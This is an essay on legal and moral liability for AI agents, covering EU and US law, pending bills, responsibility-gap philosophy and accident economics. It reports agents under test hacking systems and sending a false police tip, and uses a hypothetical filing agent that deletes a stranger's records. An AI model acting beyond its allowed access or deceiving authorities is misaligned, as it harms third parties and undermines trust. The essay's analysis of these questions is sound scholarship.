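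Product liability is less useful. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer could use this defence for an unreleased model. A test in California doesn't count as "putting into service", which means a first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. This is so even though the directive counts a company that builds a product for its own use as a manufacturer. Hugging Face couldn't claim in any case, because the directive doesn't compensate companies. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing and development would remove the developer's defence, but it wouldn't necessarily allow companies to claim.

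Regulators have more room to act. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that the Commission has also sent questions about AI Act compliance to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A fine might prevent the next incident, but it wouldn't compensate the organisation that had to clean up its systems.

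Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Anthropic disclosed another incident in October, in which models under test had sent a false tip to the police. A person named in such a tip would be very unlikely to have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

### The White House's case for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety" is for creators to be liable for what they build. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argues that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but it did not specify the consequences for companies that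 fail to do so.

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and a court can judge an incident that no regulator predicted. Both benefits depend on companies being liable, which several legal experts doubt. Stanciuc quotes the Houston law professor Gabriel Weil as saying that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main American hacking statute requires intent, and negligence law has the gaps described above. Bessent's sentence describes what Congress could enact better than it describes current law.

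Executives made an even weaker promise at the White House on 29 September, when they signed a commitment that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it gives victims nothing they could enforce.

### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed changing the law, in quite different ways.

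| Proposal | What it would do about liability | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defects | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI AGENT Act | Make agents' providers owe users care and loyalty | Introduced in 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws | Draft in September 2026 |
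| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Make developers and users liable for agents' hacking | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Make developers liable to third parties even if they took reasonable care | Draft in October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, comes closest to ordinary product liability. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a design defect, without proof of a specific one, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and wasn't caused solely by something else. That would help a victim who can't inspect the model. The bill also lets a deployer ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That condition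 is sensible because the accounting firm could drop out only when the victim had a developer able to pay.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act mainly covers an agent's duties to its own user. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), the bill requires the care of an "ordinarily prudent person" and forbids actions that will foreseeably harm the user. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The bill might have helped Sebastian Heyneman with his unwanted sponsorship, but its duties to users wouldn't protect a stranger.

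Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy responded to the test incidents with a bill that would make developers and operators of agents both civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley said it covers reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Stanciuc describes a lower standard, under which developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A company that simply overlooked a weakness might have to pay under this standard but not under a recklessness standard.

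Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act goes furthest in extending developer liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc says that reasonable care would not be a defence. If the Act covers lost business records, the company in the accounting example would no longer need the builder's complaint file to win its case.

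The Senate negotiators' draft would create a duty of care but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A federal duty would remove one obstacle to negligence claims, but victims could be worse off if the override covered state rules such as AB 316.

None of this had become law by October. In August, Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected AI bills listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual intimate images. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

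### Should developers be strictly liable?

In September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations. He then urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The combination is slightly awkward, but it makes sense if courts applying the common law can hold careless developers liable and not careful ones.

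Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the problem that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. A developer could do everything a court would ask and still expect, when it sells a million agents, that some will delete the files of strangers who don't know about the risk. Strict liability would apply even if the developer had been careful, and it would spare victims from having to prove what went wrong in a training process they have never seen.

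Herbosch makes the best opposing case, arguing that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, so existing law can handle them with targeted adjustments. Developers are usually in the best position to reduce the risk, but not always. For example, a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on the tool without applying medical expertise should be responsible for the result. If developers were always liable, users would have less reason to be careful, and developers might withhold imperfect tools that do a lot of good. Calo similarly thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

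Political critics worry more about growth. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy, and several Republican senators at the September hearing stressed competition with China. These concerns are a reason to be careful about the size of the burden, but they don't explain why people injured by agents should subsidise the industry.

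The doctor example also shows that Herbosch's argument is persuasive when a user understood the risk and took it anyway, but does little to justify leaving a loss with a third party, who made no choice that the law could encourage or discourage. The law could make the developer strictly liable to third parties and still let the developer recover money from a user who ignored a clear warning.

Herbosch would change the law in some respects, unlike a government that would rather rely on existing rules. He would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, with strict liability, and he accepts that without presumptions or similar tools, victims are "left to bear the burden themselves".

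Strict liability would still need limits. Making a developer pay for every crime committed with its model would be like making a knife manufacturer pay for every stabbing. The limits could reasonably follow the Taskforce's distinction between misuse and autonomous action, although the two can overlap when a user gives a reckless instruction and the agent chooses a worse way to carry it out.

Legislators would also have to decide which losses to cover. The EU's directive already doesn't require victims to prove fault, but the company with $200,000 of missing records can't use it.

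## Can a harm be nobody's fault?

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if it did nothing wrong. Some philosophers think AI will make such cases common, because a machine that learns can cause harm for which no human deserves blame.

In the accounting example, the builder is clearly to blame if it ignored complaints about shared folders. But suppose nobody had complained and the builder, the firm and the client all took proper care, yet the agent still deleted the other company's records. People would probably blame a clerk who did this, but it isn't clear that they can blame anyone when an agent does it.

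### Matthias's argument

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that traditional ideas of responsibility break down when machines learn. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack this control over some of the things it does.
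3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
4. So nobody deserves blame for those things.

Ordinary products fit the first premise well. The manufacturer explains in the operating manual what a machine will do, and so passes control of it to the user. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

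Matthias supports the second premise by imagining a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which causes a considerable loss. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The lift wasn't badly made either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

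The lift keeps learning after the sale, and the accounting firm's agent might not, but the argument doesn't depend on learning. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that complicated and opaque systems can cause similar problems without it. Even if the agent never changed after release, the builder couldn't list in advance every file it would delete.

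Matthias thinks society must either give up these machines, which is unrealistic, or find a way to address the gap. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lifts if it didn't properly advertise their dangers. This concession is more important than its placement suggests, because it shifts the question from what the machine did to whether anyone should have sold it.

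### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Matthias says little about the third premise, but Sparrow defends it in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It might have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

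The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they built it to make choices they couldn't predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft into battle but didn't choose the target. The military could destroy the aircraft, but that wouldn't be punishment unless it could suffer. Sparrow thinks such weapons would resemble child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to be fully responsible.

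Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use these weapons, since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. A responsibility gap is therefore a reason not to deploy the machine, and it does not excuse whoever deployed it.

The argument is also limited, because Sparrow accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon is like long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who orders the firing accepts that risk. The deletion in the accounting example requires only unpredictability, so by Sparrow's reasoning the firm could be responsible for it, much as the officer is for a stray shell.

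*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* rejects the third premise. Even if that is right, blaming the agent would do little for the company that lost its records, because the agent has no money and can't restore the files.

### Many hands

A harm can also seem to be nobody's fault because many people each contributed a little to it, and none did enough to deserve blame for the whole result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s.

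If small oversights by the model developer, the builder and the firm had combined to cause the deletion, an investigator would find three faults, each minor compared with the loss. If all three had been careful and the deletion had still happened, the investigator would find no faults.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies have long produced the problem of many hands, although AI makes it worse by adding more contributors and making their contributions harder to understand. Companies can reduce the problem by keeping better records and giving particular people clear tasks. But in the careful version, where everybody had already done their job properly, those measures would still leave nobody at fault.

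### Is control over the risk enough?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, challenges the claim that people lack the relevant kind of control. Himmelreich says a commander controls an outcome if it would reliably happen when the commander gave an order and wouldn't happen otherwise. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon on patrol doesn't control which target it bombs, because the weapon might have picked another target or none. But the commander does control whether anyone risks being bombed by it.

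Himmelreich illustrates this with a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two people at random. The killer can't choose which one dies, but that is no excuse. Similarly, the accounting firm chose to let software delete files, even though it didn't choose which records to delete. Matthias had argued that statistical knowledge about a machine's errors doesn't help in deciding who is responsible. If Himmelreich is right, it helps a great deal, because someone who knows how often an agent deletes the wrong files knows what risk they are imposing on others.

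Unlike the killer, the firm didn't intend any harm and only wanted its folders tidied. Himmelreich also describes a case in which nobody intends harm. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one of the rangers die. The commander has to answer for the decision but may not deserve blame for it.

This reply closes only part of the gap. It shows that the firm owes the other company an explanation for using the agent, but not that the firm did anything wrong. It also deals only with control, so a firm that had no reason to suspect the agent might reach other people's files could still say it didn't know.

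### Is launching the agent the wrong choice?

A more direct reply is that people deserve blame for launching a machine they know to be unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who puts a car on the road, knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, can be culpable for the accident that follows. They are more cautious about blaming the engineers who developed it, because engineers usually have less say over its release.

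This seems right for reckless launches, but every useful AI agent is somewhat unpredictable. If unpredictability were enough for blame, it would be wrong to release any AI agent, and many medicines too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply by the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if the risk is as low as the technology allows and no individual bears too much of it.

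Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this lets engineers decide what counts as low enough. They point to medical negligence, where courts have become less willing to let doctors' opinions settle what is reasonable, partly because a profession can be biased towards its own members. This is a good objection to letting engineers set the standard, but it doesn't show that somebody is at fault whenever a machine that meets a fair standard causes harm.

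Even in the careful version, the builder may have been less careful than it seems. If it knew that its agent would sometimes pick the wrong files, it could have made the agent move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them permanently. Leaving out that safeguard was a human decision, and adding it didn't require predicting which files the agent would choose. Many supposed responsibility gaps probably disappear when we ask what would have limited the damage, rather than what would have prevented the specific mistake.

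### Can blame look forward?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Find the Gap*, which is sympathetic to this approach, quotes Tigard's point that people often hold others to account because "we want to see that the future is better than the past". On this view, the other company can demand answers from the builder and the firm, and press them to change how they work, without first proving that either controlled the deletion.

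Demanding a better product is a sensible way to treat a company that will release another version next month, but it partly avoids Matthias's question, which was who deserves blame for something that has already happened. A builder can have good reasons to improve its agent without having been at fault. The demand also doesn't compensate anyone for the lost records.

### Four gaps instead of one

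Some of this disagreement arises because the critics are discussing different kinds of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which affect the careful version differently:

| Gap | What is missing | In the careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Possibly nobody does |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to others | The firm can't explain why the agent chose those files |
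| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | This doesn't arise, but would if a tax office ran the agent |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | The builder and the firm might each assume that the other protects shared folders |

Fixing one gap may leave the others open. Detailed logs might fully explain the deletion without showing that anyone deserves blame. A gap in active responsibility can also make a harm look blameless afterwards. If the builder and the firm each believed the other was responsible for shared folders, both could honestly say they had done their own job, even though a better arrangement would have made one of them responsible for the folders.

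Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing systems for "meaningful human control". This requires, among other things, that for each relevant action at least one person in the chain understands the system's limits and knows that others can rightly hold them responsible. The builder might, for example, make a named manager responsible for everything its agents delete. The manager would need the power to delay a release or add a safeguard, or the job would create another moral crumple zone.

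### Taking responsibility without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people wouldn't blame him, but they would be appalled if he shrugged and drove on. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener uses this case to argue for "strict moral answerability", the view that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they fulfilled the obligation as well as anyone could.

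The driver owes the child's parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology. Kiener bases this on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still holds after someone fails to act on it. A parent who promised to take the children to the beach today but can't has a reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. Likewise, a driver who can no longer avoid hitting the child should do the next best thing.

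Kiener thinks that when AI causes harm, many people are responsible rather than none. In one example, an engineer designs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, and the owner fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road, accelerates and skids. Neither decision would have caused the crash by itself, but both people are answerable for it. Each person remains answerable however many others contributed, though those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer.

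In the careful version, the model developer, the builder and the firm would all probably owe the other company an answer. It's less clear whether the client would. The client's request helped cause the deletion, but it's doubtful that someone using a filing assistant has an obligation to protect files they can't see.

Kiener's view includes something that talk of a gap leaves out, but it doesn't compensate the other company. An answerable party can avoid blame and legal liability by showing that it took proper care. The company could therefore receive three sincere explanations and still bear the whole $200,000 loss.

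Other philosophers want people to accept responsibility deliberately. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they aren't blameworthy for the harm. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The head of the company that built the filing agent could do something similar by announcing, before the agent went on sale, that the company would answer for anything the agent deleted.

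With such a promise, victims would at least know whom to approach. It would be much more useful if the company also set money aside to honour it.

Champagne and Tonkens's idea is appealing because a powerful person knowingly takes on a burden. A user who signs an indemnity also agrees in advance to answer for actions that nobody can foresee, but may be the least powerful person in the chain. The user has no high standing or authority over the agent, and probably clicked "accept" without realising what it meant.

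### What payment leaves unsettled

Suppose an insurer paid the other company $200,000 the next morning. The company would probably still want to know what had happened and whether it could happen again, but it might not care much whether anyone deserved blame. The parents of a child killed by a self-driving lorry would care a great deal. Payment settles some harms more fully than others, and it may leave fairly little unsettled when a company has lost business records.

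Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry more about prevention. A rich company may find it easier to pay compensation than to change its product, and legal claims generally don't cover risky behaviour that happens to harm nobody. They also note the philosopher John Danaher's concern that people who can't find a culprit may look for a scapegoat. These are reasons to want explanations and safety duties as well as payment, but not to delay payment until somebody has settled who is to blame.

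### Could the agent answer for itself?

Agents can't currently be defendants, but legislators could change that. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed exploring a form of "electronic personhood" for robots. By contrast, *Operational Agency* cites laws in Idaho and Utah that deny personhood to AI.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that a legal person doesn't have to be conscious or have all the rights of a human being. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, and a society can choose to give an agent only those that solve a practical problem. Its best example is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship. The owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies, but a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim.

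An AI agent could earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, there might be no human left to sue, but a court could seize the agent's money or shut it down. Limited legal status makes sense in this case because it gives the victim a defendant.

Suing the agent itself makes much less sense in the accounting firm's case, because the agent has a builder and a deployer. If the agent became the only defendant, those companies could decide how much money it held. With $1,000 in its account, the company it harmed would recover 0.5% of its loss. Seizing the agent wouldn't put much pressure on the builder either, because software is easy to copy, whereas a shipowner who loses a ship loses something valuable.

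Roman law had a rule with a similar weakness. *Operational Agency* explains that a master could give a slave a fund to trade with, and the slave's creditors could often claim from the master only up to the value of that fund. If the master had ordered the deal, the master owed the full amount. Applying the fund limit to AI agents would in effect let owners set a cap on their own liability to strangers.

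*Operational Agency* rejects personhood for AI agents and proposes using an agent's design as evidence about the humans behind it. A court would examine what goals the agent pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as stand-ins for intent, foresight and reasonable care. The court would then trace how each person's choices contributed to the harm. If the filing agent had information that the folder was shared, but its design rewarded finishing quickly and never made it stop to ask, that would suggest the builder was responsible.

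This is much better than suing the software, because humans and companies remain the defendants. But it could still protect them in some cases. An agent's respectable safeguards would be evidence that its builder had been careful, and whoever held the records would have a large advantage in arguing about them. In the careful version, a fair investigation would probably clear everybody and leave the other company with nothing.

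### A reason for strict liability, or an excuse

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, shows how an argument about autonomy can move responsibility towards users. His "Downstream Principle" holds whoever receives a service responsible, because they can refuse it. The owner of an agent is therefore responsible for the agent, and the end user is finally responsible for choosing to use the whole chain of services. Burgess adds that responsibility could extend to the agents themselves where tracing it to humans becomes impractical.

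The client could have refused to use the filing agent, but that doesn't mean the client could have predicted what it would do. Under the principle, users therefore bear a responsibility that Matthias would call unjust. The principle is also hard to apply to third parties, because the company that lost its records was the furthest downstream but had no chance to refuse the agent.

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the argument easier to misuse. A developer can use the conclusion to argue that nobody should pay for the deletion because nobody could have predicted it, but a legislator could accept every premise and conclude that the law should stop requiring victims to prove fault. The premises about control don't settle which of them is right, because that depends on whether it is fair to make someone pay without blaming them.

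Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for instance through taxes and insurance. Society may share the cost of a space agency's lost Mars rover, but it doesn't automatically do so when an AI agent deletes a company's files. The company is at least as blameless as the agent's builder, so the principle that blameless parties shouldn't pay can't justify leaving the company to bear the loss.

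## Who can prevent the harm most cheaply, and who can pay for it?

If nobody deserves blame for the deletion, we can't use blame to decide who should pay for it. Economists who study accident law instead ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost and who can afford the loss when prevention fails, and these may be different parties.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Preventing every accident would be wasteful, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi therefore wanted accident law to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that he also counted the costs of spreading losses badly and of running the legal system. How losses are spread matters because thousands of subscribers can share a loss that would ruin one company.

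Calabresi proposed holding the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm for the least money, strictly liable, even if it did nothing wrong. Having to pay for accidents gives that party a reason to work out which precautions are worth buying, so a court doesn't have to.

Often nobody knows who can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests that the cost should then go to whoever can most easily bargain to correct the mistake if it was put on the wrong party. In the accounting example, that is probably the agent's builder, which has a contract with every customer. If accounting firms turn out to be better at preventing deletions, the builder can offer a discount to firms that restrict the agent's access.

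The builder also has better information about failures. If one user in 1,000 suffers a bad deletion each year, a builder with 10,000 users will see about ten a year and can study them, while most users will never see one.

Calabresi and Melamed argue that when the law leaves a loss with the victim, the state has chosen to protect the party that caused it rather than stay neutral. The state would intervene if the victim's friends tried to take compensation by force.

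### A $25 safeguard

Under the Hand formula, B < P × L, a precaution is worth taking if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947) set out the formula after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody raised the alarm.

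The court made the barge's owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking because it was reasonable to expect an attendant on board during working hours in such a busy harbour. But Hand added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and the same limit seems sensible for people who supervise AI agents.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the probability in the formula should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of harm, as Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*.

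Suppose each user of the filing agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing the $200,000 loss, for an expected loss of $200 per user each year. For $25 per user, the builder could keep deleted files in a recoverable folder, which would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000. Each user could instead check every deletion, which would take $150 worth of their time each year and cut the chance to 1 in 2,000.

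| Precaution | Yearly cost per user | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| The builder's safeguard | $25 | $40 | $65 |
| Checking by the user | $150 | $100 | $250 |
| Both | $175 | $0 to $40 | $175 to $215 |

The safeguard costs $25 and prevents $160 of expected loss, while checking costs $150 and prevents $100, so only the safeguard is worth its cost. Once it is in place, checking could prevent at most another $40 of loss. A user who doesn't check would therefore not be negligent under the Hand formula, although many terms of service require users to check.

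The safeguard would still be worthwhile at six times the price, but the result depends more on how likely a deletion is. If deletions were ten times rarer, the safeguard would prevent only $16 of expected loss and the builder would be right to leave it out, though somebody would still have to bear the occasional $200,000 loss.

### A user who can't pay

Now suppose the user alone is liable and has $20,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people treat any liability greater than their assets as if it were equal to their assets. For this user, a $100,000 judgment is no worse than a $20,000 one.

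The user therefore expects to pay $20 a year, which is a thousandth of $20,000, even though the expected loss is $200. The safeguard would reduce the user's expected payment to $4, but the user won't spend $25 to save $16. Checking would save the user only $10 and cost $150. The user takes neither precaution, and victims bear $180 of the $200 expected loss.

An honest, careful user who can lose only $20,000 still has no financial reason to protect the other $180,000. Making such users solely responsible will therefore prevent few deletions, even if they all read and understand the terms.

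If the builder is liable instead and can pay, it will add the safeguard and raise its price by $65, to cover the $25 safeguard and the remaining $40 of expected loss. Users are $45 a year worse off than when they bore $20 of expected loss, but strangers are $180 better off. The overall gain is $135 per user.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence, because a party that takes proper care isn't liable. Under strict liability, the safeguard would cut the expected payment of the accounting firm with $30,000 from $30 to $6 per client. The firm wouldn't buy it, because the $24 saved is less than the safeguard costs. Under negligence, if courts accepted the safeguard as proper care, it would save the firm the whole $30 and be worth buying. The user with $20,000 wouldn't buy it under either rule.

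A developer can also be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If a faulty update deleted the files of 500 companies on the same day, the loss could reach $100 million. A start-up with $2 million could lose only that much, so it would have little more reason to prevent this than to prevent a $2 million loss.

### When the deployer is the better choice

The builder's safeguard is not always the cheapest. Suppose the accounting firm had given its agent access to the shared folder for no good reason. Withdrawing that access would take an administrator a few minutes, at a cost of about $5 per client each year, and would cut the chance of a deletion to 1 in 20,000.

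| Precaution | Yearly cost per client | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder's safeguard | $25 | $40 | $65 |
| The firm withdraws the access | $5 | $10 | $15 |

The firm is now the cheapest cost avoider. If it withdraws the access, the safeguard can save at most another $10, so it is no longer worth its $25 cost. The builder couldn't easily have withdrawn the access itself, because it doesn't know which folders each firm needs.

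Liability would give the firm enough reason to remove the access, even though it has only $30,000 to lose. Spending $5 on removal would cut the amount it expects to pay per client from $30 to $1.50, saving $28.50. When a precaution costs this little, even a party that couldn't pay for the whole loss has enough reason to take it.

But the other company would still recover at most $30,000 if the rare deletion happened. The party that should have the incentive to prevent the harm may be unable to pay for it, so someone else has to guarantee payment of the firm's liability. That could be an insurer, or it could be the builder, with a right to reclaim from the firm whatever the firm can afford.

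### Too many careful agents

Under a negligence rule, a builder that adds the safeguard has taken proper care and owes nothing for the deletions that still happen. There would be about two a year with 10,000 users and about 200 a year with a million users, and those 200 would cost strangers $40 million.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains this using taxis. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take proper care aren't liable for the pedestrians they still hit, so their fares don't include the cost of those accidents. Because rides are too cheap, people take too many, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of accidents and passengers take fewer trips. Similarly, the price of the filing agent would include the remaining $40 of expected loss only if the builder had to pay it.

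Weil adds that negligence law gives people too little reason to choose a safer kind of activity. Courts consider whether someone kept a rottweiler under control, but rarely whether they should have bought a poodle. Similarly, a court might examine how carefully a firm configured an agent that can run any command on a computer, without considering whether a less powerful agent would have been enough. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would need to consider the less powerful agent itself.

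Strict liability also has a weakness, because it can leave victims with too little reason to take precautions. A company could have prevented most of the loss by keeping a backup, perhaps for less than anyone else. Shavell proves that no rule based only on the parties' care and the amount of harm can give both sides ideal incentives. A reasonable compromise is strict liability with less compensation for victims who neglect ordinary precautions, so that companies still have a reason to make backups.

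### When a contract can correct the law

Sometimes it hardly matters whom the law makes liable. If the records belonged to the client and the client had to bear their loss, it would expect to lose $200 a year and would pay the builder $25 for the safeguard. If the builder were liable instead, it would add the safeguard anyway. Having few assets wouldn't distort the client's choice, because the records would be its own.

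According to Calabresi and Melamed, this works perfectly only if everyone has full knowledge and can negotiate without cost or obstacles. The market for agents falls well short of those conditions. Shavell gives the example of diners who know how often restaurants cause food poisoning in general, but can't tell which restaurants are clean. Restaurants have no reason to spend more on hygiene, because they can't charge more for it. Customers may likewise know that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, but be unable to compare one agent with another. They will then pick the cheaper agent, and the builder that added a $25 safeguard will lose business.

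Bargaining with strangers is much harder. The company that lost its records would gladly have paid for the safeguard, but it didn't know the agent existed. Even if it had known, other companies using the folder would also have benefited, so each might have waited for another to pay.

A contract between the builder and the user can also make matters worse. If the builder is liable to strangers, it charges the user $65 more. If the user is liable instead, the user bears an expected loss of $20. Both would prefer to make the user liable, even with no deception between them, because they save money at the strangers' expense. The law shouldn't let them do this. An indemnity, in which the user agrees to reimburse the builder, does less damage as long as strangers can still sue the builder. A user with $20,000 could reduce the builder's expected bill only from $200 to $180, so the safeguard would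 still be worth adding.

### People who chose the agent and people who didn't

Herbosch bases an economic analysis of AI liability on this difference. He contrasts a client who uses an AI tool instead of a lawyer with a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. Unlike the cyclist, the client chose to rely on AI and can rely on it less, for instance by asking a lawyer to check important documents. Clients have a reason to do so if they bear some of their own losses.

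That argument holds only if the client knows what the tool gets wrong. Developers often can't explain this fully, so Herbosch thinks they should often have to compensate even people who chose the AI, but less if those people were careless.

Leaving the loss with the cyclist does nothing to prevent harm, because people can't avoid a danger they don't know about. Herbosch would give outsiders a claim against both the developer and the deployer. He thinks existing law needs only targeted changes, but he favours strict liability towards outsiders on economic grounds. He makes an exception for deployers, whose duty would depend on what the developer had told them. If the developer concealed the complaints about shared folders, the accounting firm would owe less care than if the developer had clearly warned it. If the firm had full information about a simple agent, its duty would come close to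 strict liability.

This division between the builder and the firm seems fair. It also gives the builder a reason to disclose faults, because each useful warning moves some of the responsibility to the firm.

### What insurers covered in 2026

Businesses usually insure against losses they can't afford. Until recently, many had some cover for AI without knowing it, because their policies didn't mention AI and so didn't exclude it. The law firm Fenwick explains that cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and that technology companies' errors-and-omissions policies, which pay for professional mistakes, could cover software failures.

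In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, which it defines as any trained model "with the ability to create content or responses". That definition would include the model inside the filing agent. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* quotes a presenter who thought such wording could exclude "any loss where AI played a role".

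The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for errors-and-omissions policies and policies that protect company directors. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. The accounting firm would probably rely on an errors-and-omissions policy to pay the other company's claim, and a policy with this exclusion would not cover it.

It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO wording, but nobody knew how many would adopt it. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November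 exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and that most customers hadn't checked theirs.

Jones Day (2026) suggests that some older policies, such as cyber or property cover, could still pay when an AI failure interrupts a business. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and agents raise new questions about this. The firm had given the filing agent access, so the agent didn't hack anything.

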